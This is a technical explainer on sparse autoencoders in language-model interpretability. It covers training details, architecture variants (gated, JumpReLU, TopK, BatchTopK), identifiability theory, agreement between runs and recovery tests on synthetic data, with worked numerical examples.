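During training, every column of *D* must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all its activations and double the length of every column. The reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would be half as large, but the code would be no sparser. Bricken and colleagues first enforced this by resetting the lengths to 1 after every update. They got a slightly lower loss by removing, before each update, the part of the gradient that would change a column's length.

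### Which weights are the feature directions

Researchers treat the columns of the decoder as the feature directions. The rows of the encoder instead serve to detect each feature while ignoring similar ones.

For example, suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 37 degrees apart. If the encoder used (1, 0) to detect the first feature, it would get a false reading of 0.8 whenever only the second was present at strength 1. The row (1, −1.33) avoids this because its dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. The decoder still needs (1, 0) to rebuild the first feature, so the cosine similarity between the encoder row and its decoder column is only 0.6.

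A latent's encoder and decoder weights also differ in trained autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The latents had similar decoder columns, but their encoder rows were less similar, which helped to distinguish them. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights. Many autoencoders force the two sets of weights to be equal, and these results are a reason not to do so here.

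### Dead latents

During training, some latents stop activating on any input. These dead latents waste space in the dictionary. They have little chance of recovering because the ReLU has a slope of zero below its threshold, so they receive no gradient through it.

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents during training. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the loss on 819,200 activation vectors and drew one vector for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the vector's loss. They scaled this vector to length 1 and used it as the latent's new decoder column.

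The encoder row took the same direction but only a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and its bias was reset to zero. The revived latent therefore responded weakly, and only to inputs similar to the one that had seeded it. Resampling also reset the optimiser's stored values for these weights. It lowered the total loss and produced more latents that seemed interpretable, but it caused sudden spikes in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge.

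Other latents still activate, but on only about one token in ten million. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of these and suspected that they were artifacts of training that reflected nothing in the language model.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty reduces the number of active latents, but it also makes the active ones too weak. Take an activation vector of length 2 that lies exactly along one dictionary direction. The correct activation is 2. With *λ* = 1, an activation of *a* has the loss

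(2 − *a*)² + *a*.

The slope of this loss is −2(2 − *a*) + 1, which is zero at *a* = 1.5. The loss there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 for a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower loss by reconstructing 2 as 1.5, even though this does not make the code any sparser.

The best activation for a true strength *t* is *t* − *λ*/2, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* = 1, a strength of 2 loses a quarter of its value, a strength of 1 loses half, and a strength of 0.5 becomes zero. Multiplying every activation by the same number cannot undo this, because weak features lose a larger share than strong ones.

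Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, describe shrinkage as one reason sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations inaccurately. They cite an experiment on Pythia-70m, a small language model, in which replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so this increase is a large loss of performance, though shrinkage may not account for all of it.

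Researchers can rescale the activations after training, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that this is not always enough. The penalty also affects the encoder and decoder directions the autoencoder learns, and rescaling does not correct those.

### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an encoder has to select the active latents and estimate their strengths. The L1 penalty helps with selection but distorts the estimates. Their gated autoencoder separates these tasks. A gate outputs 1 or 0 for each latent, a second calculation estimates the latent's strength, and the activation is the product of the two.

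The penalty applies only to the gate. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient, so the penalty uses the positive part of the gate's value before the jump. An extra loss term trains these values to reconstruct the activation vector as well, so that the gate learns to select useful latents. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it does not distort the dictionary.

In tests on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as the baseline for similar reconstruction quality, and largely removed shrinkage. Gated autoencoders take up to 50% more compute to train, so the baseline was given 50% more latents to compensate. Human ratings did not establish that either type was easier to interpret.

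The gate and the strength calculation share their weights except for scale and bias, which makes the gated encoder equivalent to a simpler one with a JumpReLU. A JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, it leaves 2 as 2, whereas an ordinary ReLU can zero out values below 0.5 only if the bias subtracts 0.5 from everything, which turns 2 into 1.5. JumpReLU autoencoders learn their thresholds during training.

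TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. For each input, they keep the *k* largest latent values and set the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses L0 directly, but a simple input gets as many active latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. After training, it uses a threshold estimated from the data so that an input's code does not depend on the rest of the batch.

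The example below applies these rules to two inputs and three latents, with the same threshold for every latent:

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the rule | 2.0, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2.0, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, one per input | 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, one per input on average | 2.0, 0.7, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

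No sparse autoencoder variant is best on every measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had mixed results when compared on how much their reconstructions harmed the predictions of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model.

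All of these variants allow only positive activations. If a model uses both directions along a line, the dictionary needs two latents pointing opposite ways, and Nelson and colleagues note that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. AbsTopK avoids this by keeping the *k* values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. Other designs change the dictionary itself. For example, "Matryoshka" dictionaries nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

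### What a single pass can miss

Solving a separate problem for each input takes a lot of computation. An encoder avoids this by applying one learned formula to all inputs, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code that the encoder produces for an input and the best sparse code for that input.

A ReLU encoder can compute the wrong strengths even when the dictionary is exactly right. In the three-colour example, it computes the strength correctly as long as only one colour is active, but it can fail when two are. When red and green are active, green's strength is 1.15 times the second coordinate. When green and blue are active, it is 0.58 times the second coordinate minus the first coordinate. A ReLU latent computes the same weighted sum whenever it is on, so it cannot match both formulas. For a mixture of green at 1 and blue at 0.4,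 weights that are correct for red and green would give green a strength of only 0.6. ISTA gets both mixtures right because each round accounts for what the other directions have already explained.

O'Neill and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, an encoder that takes one weighted sum per latent and applies a simple function cannot recover every sparse code, even under conditions where compressed sensing can. The theorem covers all possible combinations of features, so an encoder may still do well on the combinations common in its training data.

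They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. With the true dictionary fixed, adding a hidden layer to the encoder raised the average correlation with the true feature strengths by nearly 10%. Optimising the code for each input separately did best. An earlier result by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, which Nelson and colleagues cite, also suggests that the encoder's simple form is the problem. Even when trained on solved examples, a network needed a special recurrent design to predict sparse codes well.

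O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether stronger encoders produce less meaningful latents in a real model. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small activations, one with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, one with an autoencoder that had an extra hidden layer in its encoder, and one with an iterative solver. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The predictions had a median F1 score of 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer and about 0.6 for each of the other methods.

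The extra layer therefore did not make the latents harder to describe. But the score does not measure whether GPT-2 itself uses the latents, so the worry that some methods are too strong remains. Tests on synthetic data have found that stronger encoders can fit noise. The iterative solver did no better than the ordinary autoencoder, and O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning.

A better encoder may not help much if the dictionary is wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data, then kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with FISTA. FISTA recovered the true feature strengths only slightly better than the original encoders had, because many of the learned directions were far from the true ones. With the true dictionary, it recovered the strengths almost perfectly, so they concluded that learning the dictionary is the main difficulty.

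The classical method of alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates found better dictionaries when there were up to a few hundred features. With 5,000 features it also failed, and the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. The method was also run on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents, so classical learning is possible at a larger scale than is commonly thought. On eight text-classification tasks, classifiers using its codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for classifiers using codes from a TopK autoencoder with the same number of latents.

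Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, put more of the blame on the encoder. They link several common faults to the use of one encoder for all inputs. These include dead latents, latents that are active too often, splitting (several latents share one feature) and absorption (a specialised latent takes over some of the inputs that a more general one should respond to). Refining the encoder's codes separately for each input, or doing without the encoder, made these faults much less severe. As a compromise that needs less computation, they propose dividing the latents into groups so that a single encoding formula does not have to suit them all.

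These findings are consistent with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results, because a method can reduce visible faults in the codes without finding the true directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where the true features are unknown. An encoder that comes closer to the best sparse code solves the mathematical problem more accurately, but that code may still not correspond to the features researchers are looking for.

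## When the true directions can be recovered at all, and whether repeated runs agree

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its training data perfectly and still have the wrong directions. Some differences from the true directions are harmless. Reordering the latents doesn't affect the reconstruction, and neither does reversing or rescaling a direction if its activations change to compensate. Unit-length decoder columns usually fix the scale and nonnegative activations usually fix the sign, but the order remains arbitrary.

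The remaining ambiguity in the dictionary does matter. Suppose every input in the three-colour example has two active colours, and all three directions are rotated by 30 degrees, so that they point at 30, 150 and 270 degrees. Red and green at strength 1 add up to the point (0.5, 0.87). The rotated dictionary rebuilds this point exactly, with its first direction at strength 1.15 and its second at 0.58. It can rebuild every other point too, because when three directions surround the origin, any point in the plane can be reached using at most two of them at positive strengths. The wrong dictionary therefore has zero reconstruction error and codes as sparse as the true ones.

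If only one colour is active at a time, the points lie on three rays. A dictionary that can use only one latent per input must then have its directions along those rays, so the answer is unique.

### When a sparse code is unique

When the dictionary is already known, whether each activation vector has only one sparse code depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero.

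Codes with at most *k* active latents are unique exactly when the dictionary's spark is greater than 2*k*. If two different codes gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a nontrivial weighted sum of at most 2*k* columns that equals zero, which a spark above 2*k* rules out. If the spark is 2*k* or less, some set of at most 2*k* columns is linearly dependent. Splitting the terms of its zero sum across the equation, with at most *k* on each side, gives two codes for the same vector.

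In the colour example, any two directions are independent, but red + green + blue = 0, so the spark is 3. The condition holds with one active feature, which requires a spark greater than 2, but fails with two, which requires a spark greater than 4. Since red + green = −blue, the point (0.5, 0.87) can be coded as both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1).

Requiring non-negative strengths removes the second code. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three strengths leaves the point unchanged, and every alternative code arises this way. Only one choice of that number leaves no strength negative and at least one at zero, so every point in the plane has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active colours. But the rotated dictionary also gives every point exactly one such code, so having unique codes does not guarantee that the directions are unique.

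Non-negative activations also complicate the classical theory, because they lead to pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions. The directions in such a pair sum to zero, so the spark drops to 2 and the condition fails even for *k* = 1. Nelson and colleagues list these pairs among the reasons it is unclear how far the classical theory applies to sparse autoencoders.

In *d* dimensions, any *d* + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark of an overcomplete dictionary is at most *d* + 1 and *k* can be at most *d*/2. Random directions have the maximum spark with probability 1, but a learned dictionary might have a smaller one. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that checking this is impractical because computing the spark is NP-hard.

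### Small errors and the number of dimensions

The spark condition rules out only exact coincidences. If two very different codes give almost the same vector, a small reconstruction error is enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property (RIP) is a stronger condition that prevents this. It requires that

(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

for some *δ* below 1 and every list *z* with few non-zero entries. To compare codes with *k* active latents, *z* must be allowed 2*k* non-zero entries, because it stands for the difference between two codes. The left-hand inequality then means that different codes give clearly different vectors. If two codes both rebuild an activation vector to within a distance *ε*, the codes themselves can differ by at most 2*ε*/√(1 − *δ*).

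For the colours, *z* = (1, 1, 0) has squared length 2 and gives a point of squared length 1, a ratio of 0.5. For *z* = (1, −1, 0) the ratio is 1.5. These are the smallest and largest ratios when *z* has two non-zero entries, so the property holds with *δ* = 0.5 when one colour is active. When two can be active, the difference *z* can be (1, 1, 1), which gives the zero vector, so no *δ* below 1 works.

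Random directions satisfy the property with high probability once *d* is at least a constant times *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *n* is the number of features. There are at least (*n*/*k*)ᵏ ways to choose which *k* features are active, and the property must hold for all of them. The chance that any one choice fails shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, so *d* only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices.

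For 40 active features out of 4,096, *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 185. The language model Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so it meets the bound if the constant multiplying this term is at most about 4. This bound underlies the earlier comparison between a sparse solver and a linear read-out, whose required width grows nearly with *k*². Shi and colleagues stress that such a guarantee applies to a trained network only if its own directions have the necessary property. Nobody can check this directly for a large dictionary, since 4,096 directions have more than 10⁹⁶ combinations of 40.

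### From unique codes to unique directions

When the dictionary is unknown as well, the data must contain varied combinations of features. If features 1 and 2 are always active together, their inputs fill a plane, and any two directions in that plane can rebuild them. Inputs with features 1 and 3 fill a second plane, which meets the first only along the direction of feature 1, so the overlap isolates that direction. The strengths must vary too, because if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same ratio, their inputs would all lie on a line.

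Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a classical theorem that makes this precise. For *n* directions and at most *k* active at once, there is a set of

*k* × (number of ways to choose *k* from *n*)²

sparse codes that determines the dictionary. Any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and fit the resulting data exactly, with codes of at most *k* entries, must be the same up to order and scale. For 16 features with three active, the set has 940,800 codes. Song and colleagues' own experiment of that size nearly recovered the dictionary from 50,000 inputs, so the theorem asks for far more than is needed. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the number has 195 digits.

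A newer theorem allows the competing dictionary to have a different size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that feature strengths are non-negative and vary freely within every combination of *k* features. They compare only dictionaries in which different sparse codes give clearly different vectors. Under these conditions, no dictionary can fit the data exactly with fewer than *k* latents per input, and a dictionary with fewer directions than the true one must use at least 2*k* latents on some inputs. The example of colours with two active at once does not contradict this, because it fails the requirement that different sparse codes give clearly different vectors.

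Trained networks may not satisfy the assumptions of any of these theorems. Their activation vectors may not be exact sums of a few fixed directions, and some features may always occur together. The researcher does not know *n* or *k*. Reconstruction is also far from exact. Nelson and colleagues' standard TopK autoencoder for Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activation vectors scaled to length 1. Even if every assumption about the data held, training might stop at a poor solution because the loss has many local minima.

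Song and colleagues argue that TopK training nevertheless pushes towards the conditions of their theorem, because it fixes the number of active latents and reduces the reconstruction error. They also rely on a round-trip property, where encoding a vector built from a sparse code returns the same code. If this holds for every code with *k* active latents, no two such codes give the same vector, so the spark condition follows.

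But the earlier limit on single-pass encoders also applies here. An ordinary TopK encoder can't return every code exactly when the dictionary is overcomplete and two or more latents can be active. The property could still hold approximately for the combinations that occur in the data, so the argument gives a reason to hope that runs will agree but doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether repeated runs find the same latents

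Researchers can test whether runs agree without knowing the true features. They train two autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and compare the results. Since the latents have no fixed order, researchers usually start by pairing them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

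Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two sparse autoencoders trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents once by their encoder rows and once by their decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. They found that 42% of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Meta's larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

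Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

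Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.80 between the decoder directions of paired latents from different runs. Agreement was higher for latents that were active more often, averaging 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most common.

| Work | Autoencoders | Measure of agreement | Result |
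|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | same partner, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | same partner, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | mean decoder cosine | 0.80 |

A mean cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the latents recur. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the mean would be 0.69, but no pair would exceed 0.7. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show how much the measures can differ for a single pair of dictionaries, in this case BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens. The mean decoder cosine was 0.45, and matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% met Paulo and Belrose's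 full definition of shared.

Having the same partner in both pairings is a weak test, since the best available match may still be poor. In a pair of ReLU autoencoders from the same work, both pairings matched a latent for medical terms with one for mathematical expressions and code. At 50 million tokens, the share of BatchTopK latents that met the full definition rose to 29%. Most latents therefore still differed, even though reconstruction was already very close to that of the autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens.

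The choice of measure probably explains much of the gap between 42% and 0.80, but not all of it. In Song and colleagues' results, 83% of pairs have a decoder cosine above 0.58. Requiring at least 0.7 on both encoder and decoder would lower that share, though not obviously to 42%. Song and colleagues' dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues chose each autoencoder's settings to maximise agreement, so 0.80 is what tuning can achieve rather than the result of a typical run.

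The two groups also disagree about which architectures are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK ones on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most stable on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active latents, which lowered their average stability. This may explain part of the disagreement, but neither paper resolves it.

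### What happens to the latents that do not recur

A latent can fail to recur because it was an accident of one run, or because another run represented the same part of activation space with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to separate these cases by training 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in a dictionary of 16,384, they counted how many other runs contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but many latents appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

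The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Their automatic descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable ones still had a much larger effect on both reconstruction and next-token prediction.

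The individual directions changed from run to run, but the space they covered changed little. The main dimensions of the unstable directions in one run also accounted for most of the unstable directions in another. This resembles the rotated colour dictionary, where different directions describe the same plane equally well. It suggests that many unstable latents reflect something real in the activations, but that no single one should be read as a feature.

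Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the directions that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. But that training made some of the directions less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

### The same directions can give different codes

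Most comparisons cover only the dictionary. A researcher who wants to know which features are present in a particular input also needs the codes to agree. Nelson and colleagues prove that the codes can disagree even when the dictionary is perfectly stable.

Their proof constructs a dictionary that contains two different pairs of directions for the same plane. In one version, the first pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second is (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The point (1, 1) is then the sum of the first pair with both strengths at 1, or of the second pair with both at about 0.75. Both codes have two active latents and zero error. Two autoencoders could share this dictionary and still use different latents for every point in the plane. The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained ones are this badly arranged.

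Nelson and colleagues measured the problem in practice by pairing the latents of two runs and, for each input, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either. For TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, the dictionaries had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, but this overlap was only 0.40. With 40 active latents per input, that corresponds to about 23 in common. Some of the mismatch must come from differences between the dictionaries rather than from unstable codes.

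Their remedy, the identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE), changes the standard design in up to three ways:

- AbsTopK activations, which can be negative, replace TopK ones.
- An extra penalty pushes directions that are likely to be active together towards right angles.
- In one version, iSAE-ME, an encoder with five rounds replaces the single pass, much as ISTA refines its codes.

The penalty is a practical substitute for the RIP. It uses only the 2*k* latents with the largest encoder values on each input, rather than testing every combination of latents. For two directions with dot product *c*, the penalty is *c*², so it would be 0.25 for red and green.

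Nelson and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries and codes from two runs match approximately, up to order and sign, if this weaker condition holds, the reconstruction error is low, and the combinations and strengths are varied enough. The match becomes exact as the error goes to zero. After the paper was accepted, they formalised the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In doing so, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and they replaced it.

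On generated data with independent random directions, the complete remedy raised the overlap between codes from 0.11 to 0.997. The results on Pythia-160M were quite different:

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Mean dictionary cosine | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE (AbsTopK and penalty) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
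| iSAE-ME (with five-round encoder) | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative activations improved the agreement between runs most, while adding the penalty and the five-round encoder reduced it. Of the four versions, the one with the lowest reconstruction error had the least stable dictionary and codes. On the vision model DINOv2, the penalty improved the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59, but the five-round encoder again reduced it. The remedy's near-perfect result on generated data does not carry over to real activations. Nelson and colleagues suspect the cause is that training fails to find the best solution.

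### Putting the latents in order

Wang and colleagues try to improve agreement between runs by removing the freedom to reorder the latents. An ordinary autoencoder is trained to reconstruct well only with its whole dictionary. Their ordered sparse autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct well with just the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on, which favors putting the most useful latents first. Matryoshka autoencoders do something similar with a few large groups of latents, but do not fix the order within each group.

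Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution to this training problem is the true dictionary in the correct order if the spark condition holds, the strengths are non-negative and the true features can be ranked by frequency. Fixing the order alone would help little, since the Hungarian algorithm already accounts for differences in order. The hope is that fixing it also steers different runs towards the same solution.

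On Gemma-2-2B this worked only partly. With 4,096 latents, repeated runs of the ordered autoencoders agreed more about the order of the latents than runs of Matryoshka autoencoders did. Their directions also agreed more over the early part of the dictionary, up to somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 latents, but less over the whole dictionary.

### Agreement and truth

If two runs both recover a true feature, their latents for it must be close together. Latents that each have a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction are 18 degrees from it, so they are at most 36 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.80 with each other. Two latents with a cosine of 0.45 are 63 degrees apart, so if they are meant to represent the same feature, at least one is more than 31 degrees from the true direction.

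This reasoning applies only to latents that represent the same feature, and a dictionary with more latents than features has spare ones. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 160 latents on generated data with 80 features. The 80 best latents matched the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.95, but the mean cosine between runs was only 0.77. The mean between runs also includes the other 80 latents, which different runs can use differently.

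Agreement between runs does not show that the directions are the true ones. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time if the variances differ, but it cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, so it misses some true directions when they outnumber the dimensions. Autoencoders with the same design, data and loss can also share an error, such as merging two features that always occur together.

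Song and colleagues, based on their own generated data, describe agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on agreement with the true directions. Wang and colleagues' toy data provide a counterexample, in which ordinary autoencoders had a mean cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true directions. A shared starting point can also inflate agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed, and they think this probably helped an earlier study match latents across neighbouring layers.

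Runs are less likely to agree by chance when they use different training data. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on different text collections for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with a median of 1% for principal components. In a separate comparison of dictionary sizes, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072.

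These results make it less likely that the shared directions are accidents of one dataset or dictionary size, but a bias common to all the autoencoders could still produce them. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that true features exist. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and describe the latents as one valid approximate decomposition, because others may reconstruct the activations equally well.

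## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Researchers can use synthetic data to check whether learned directions are the true ones, which agreement between runs does not establish. They choose the feature directions, generate activation vectors from them, train an autoencoder on the vectors alone, and compare its dictionary with the chosen directions. Autoencoders recovered nearly every feature in an influential early test, but very few in several tests published in 2026.

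### The 2022 experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture published the early test in December 2022. They had not expected the autoencoder to work so well. It is trained only to reconstruct its input with sparse activations, and they thought it might do this using the wrong directions.

They made about 15 million activation vectors, each in three steps:

1. Take a fixed set of 512 true feature directions, drawn at random in 256 dimensions.
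2. Choose which features are active, five on average.
3. Give each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1, and add up the directions weighted by their strengths.

To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and correlated the features' activity. They drew a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, with the numbers correlated across features. They multiplied these by a factor that shrank exponentially down the list, which made later features rarer, and used the scaled results as the probabilities that the features would be active.

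The correlations this produces are weak. In an extreme case, the probabilities of two features always rise and fall together and are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *m*. Each feature is then active on a fraction *m*/2 of all inputs. The first tends to be active when both probabilities are high, so the second is active on 2*m*/3 of the inputs where the first is active. The presence of one feature therefore makes the other only a third more likely.

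### Measuring recovery

To compare the learned dictionary with the true directions, the Conjecture researchers used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true direction *f*ᵢ, it takes the cosine with the closest learned direction *d*ⱼ, and then averages over the *n* true features:

MMCS = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*f*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ)

Suppose an autoencoder trained on the three colours learns the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The cosines are:

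| True feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, −0.8) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |
| green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.39 | 0.87 |
| blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The MMCS is the average of the last column, 0.95. The order of the latents does not affect it, and the dictionary can be larger or smaller than the set of true features.

A dictionary can have a high MMCS and still be faulty. Learned directions that match no true feature do not lower the score, so a dictionary could have an MMCS of 1 and thousands of meaningless latents. Two features can also have the same learned direction as their closest match. A dictionary with only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has an MMCS of 0.67 on the colours, because green and blue each have a cosine of 0.5 with the second direction.

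The MMCS expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. In a plane, three evenly spaced directions have an MMCS of at least 0.5 with the colours, no matter how the three directions are rotated. In 256 dimensions, 512 random directions would have an MMCS of only about 0.19 with the true ones, so a value near 1 is strong evidence of recovery.

### What the 2022 experiment found

With 512 latents, the MMCS was close to 1 for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. When the coefficient was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs well with the wrong directions. When it was too high, too few latents were active.

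With the coefficient fixed at 0.1, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely when it had between one and eight times as many latents as there were features. Above eight times, the MMCS fell only slowly.

Larger dictionaries worked best with larger penalty coefficients, at least partly because of how the researchers defined the penalty. They later clarified that they had averaged the activations over the latents instead of summing them, so doubling the number of latents halves the penalty on each one.

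Other researchers reproduced these results with their own code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated them. Tristan Hume, who was working on a similar method at Anthropic, wrote that his team had tried only synthetic data with uncorrelated, equally common features, so Conjecture's test was harder. The Conjecture researchers also tried the method on a small language model, but the results were much less clear.

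### Directions chosen by hand

One reader objected that the Conjecture researchers had put the features into superposition by hand, and suggested that they could instead have trained a toy model like that of Elhage and colleagues and tried to extract features from its activations. The researchers replied that such a model spreads its directions roughly as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are spread out in much the same way. They later said the feedback had made them less confident in their way of generating data.

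*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes autoencoders trained on the activations of toy models with two hidden dimensions. The toy models had learned to store features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The autoencoders found directions for combinations of features instead of single features, whatever the learning rate or sparsity coefficient. This result mostly held even when 75% of the training examples contained only one feature.

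These models are an extreme case because each feature was active on about half of the inputs. When two features are so often active together, one latent for the combination gives a sparser code than a separate latent for each feature. The result therefore does not show whether hand-made directions are easier to recover when features are rare.

### More features and fewer dimensions

Conjecture's data had only two features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) considered this too easy, because autoencoders for real models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features activated independently, with 20 active on average.

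The tests used four types of autoencoder, each trained with the correct number of latents and a target L0 of 20. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000.

| Autoencoder | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

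When the features occurred equally often, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance, which means their squared error was about a third of the error from always outputting the average vector. When the frequencies were unequal, all four types explained about 71%.

In the unequal case, the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features, which explains how reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK could therefore miss more than half of the features with little effect on its reconstruction error.

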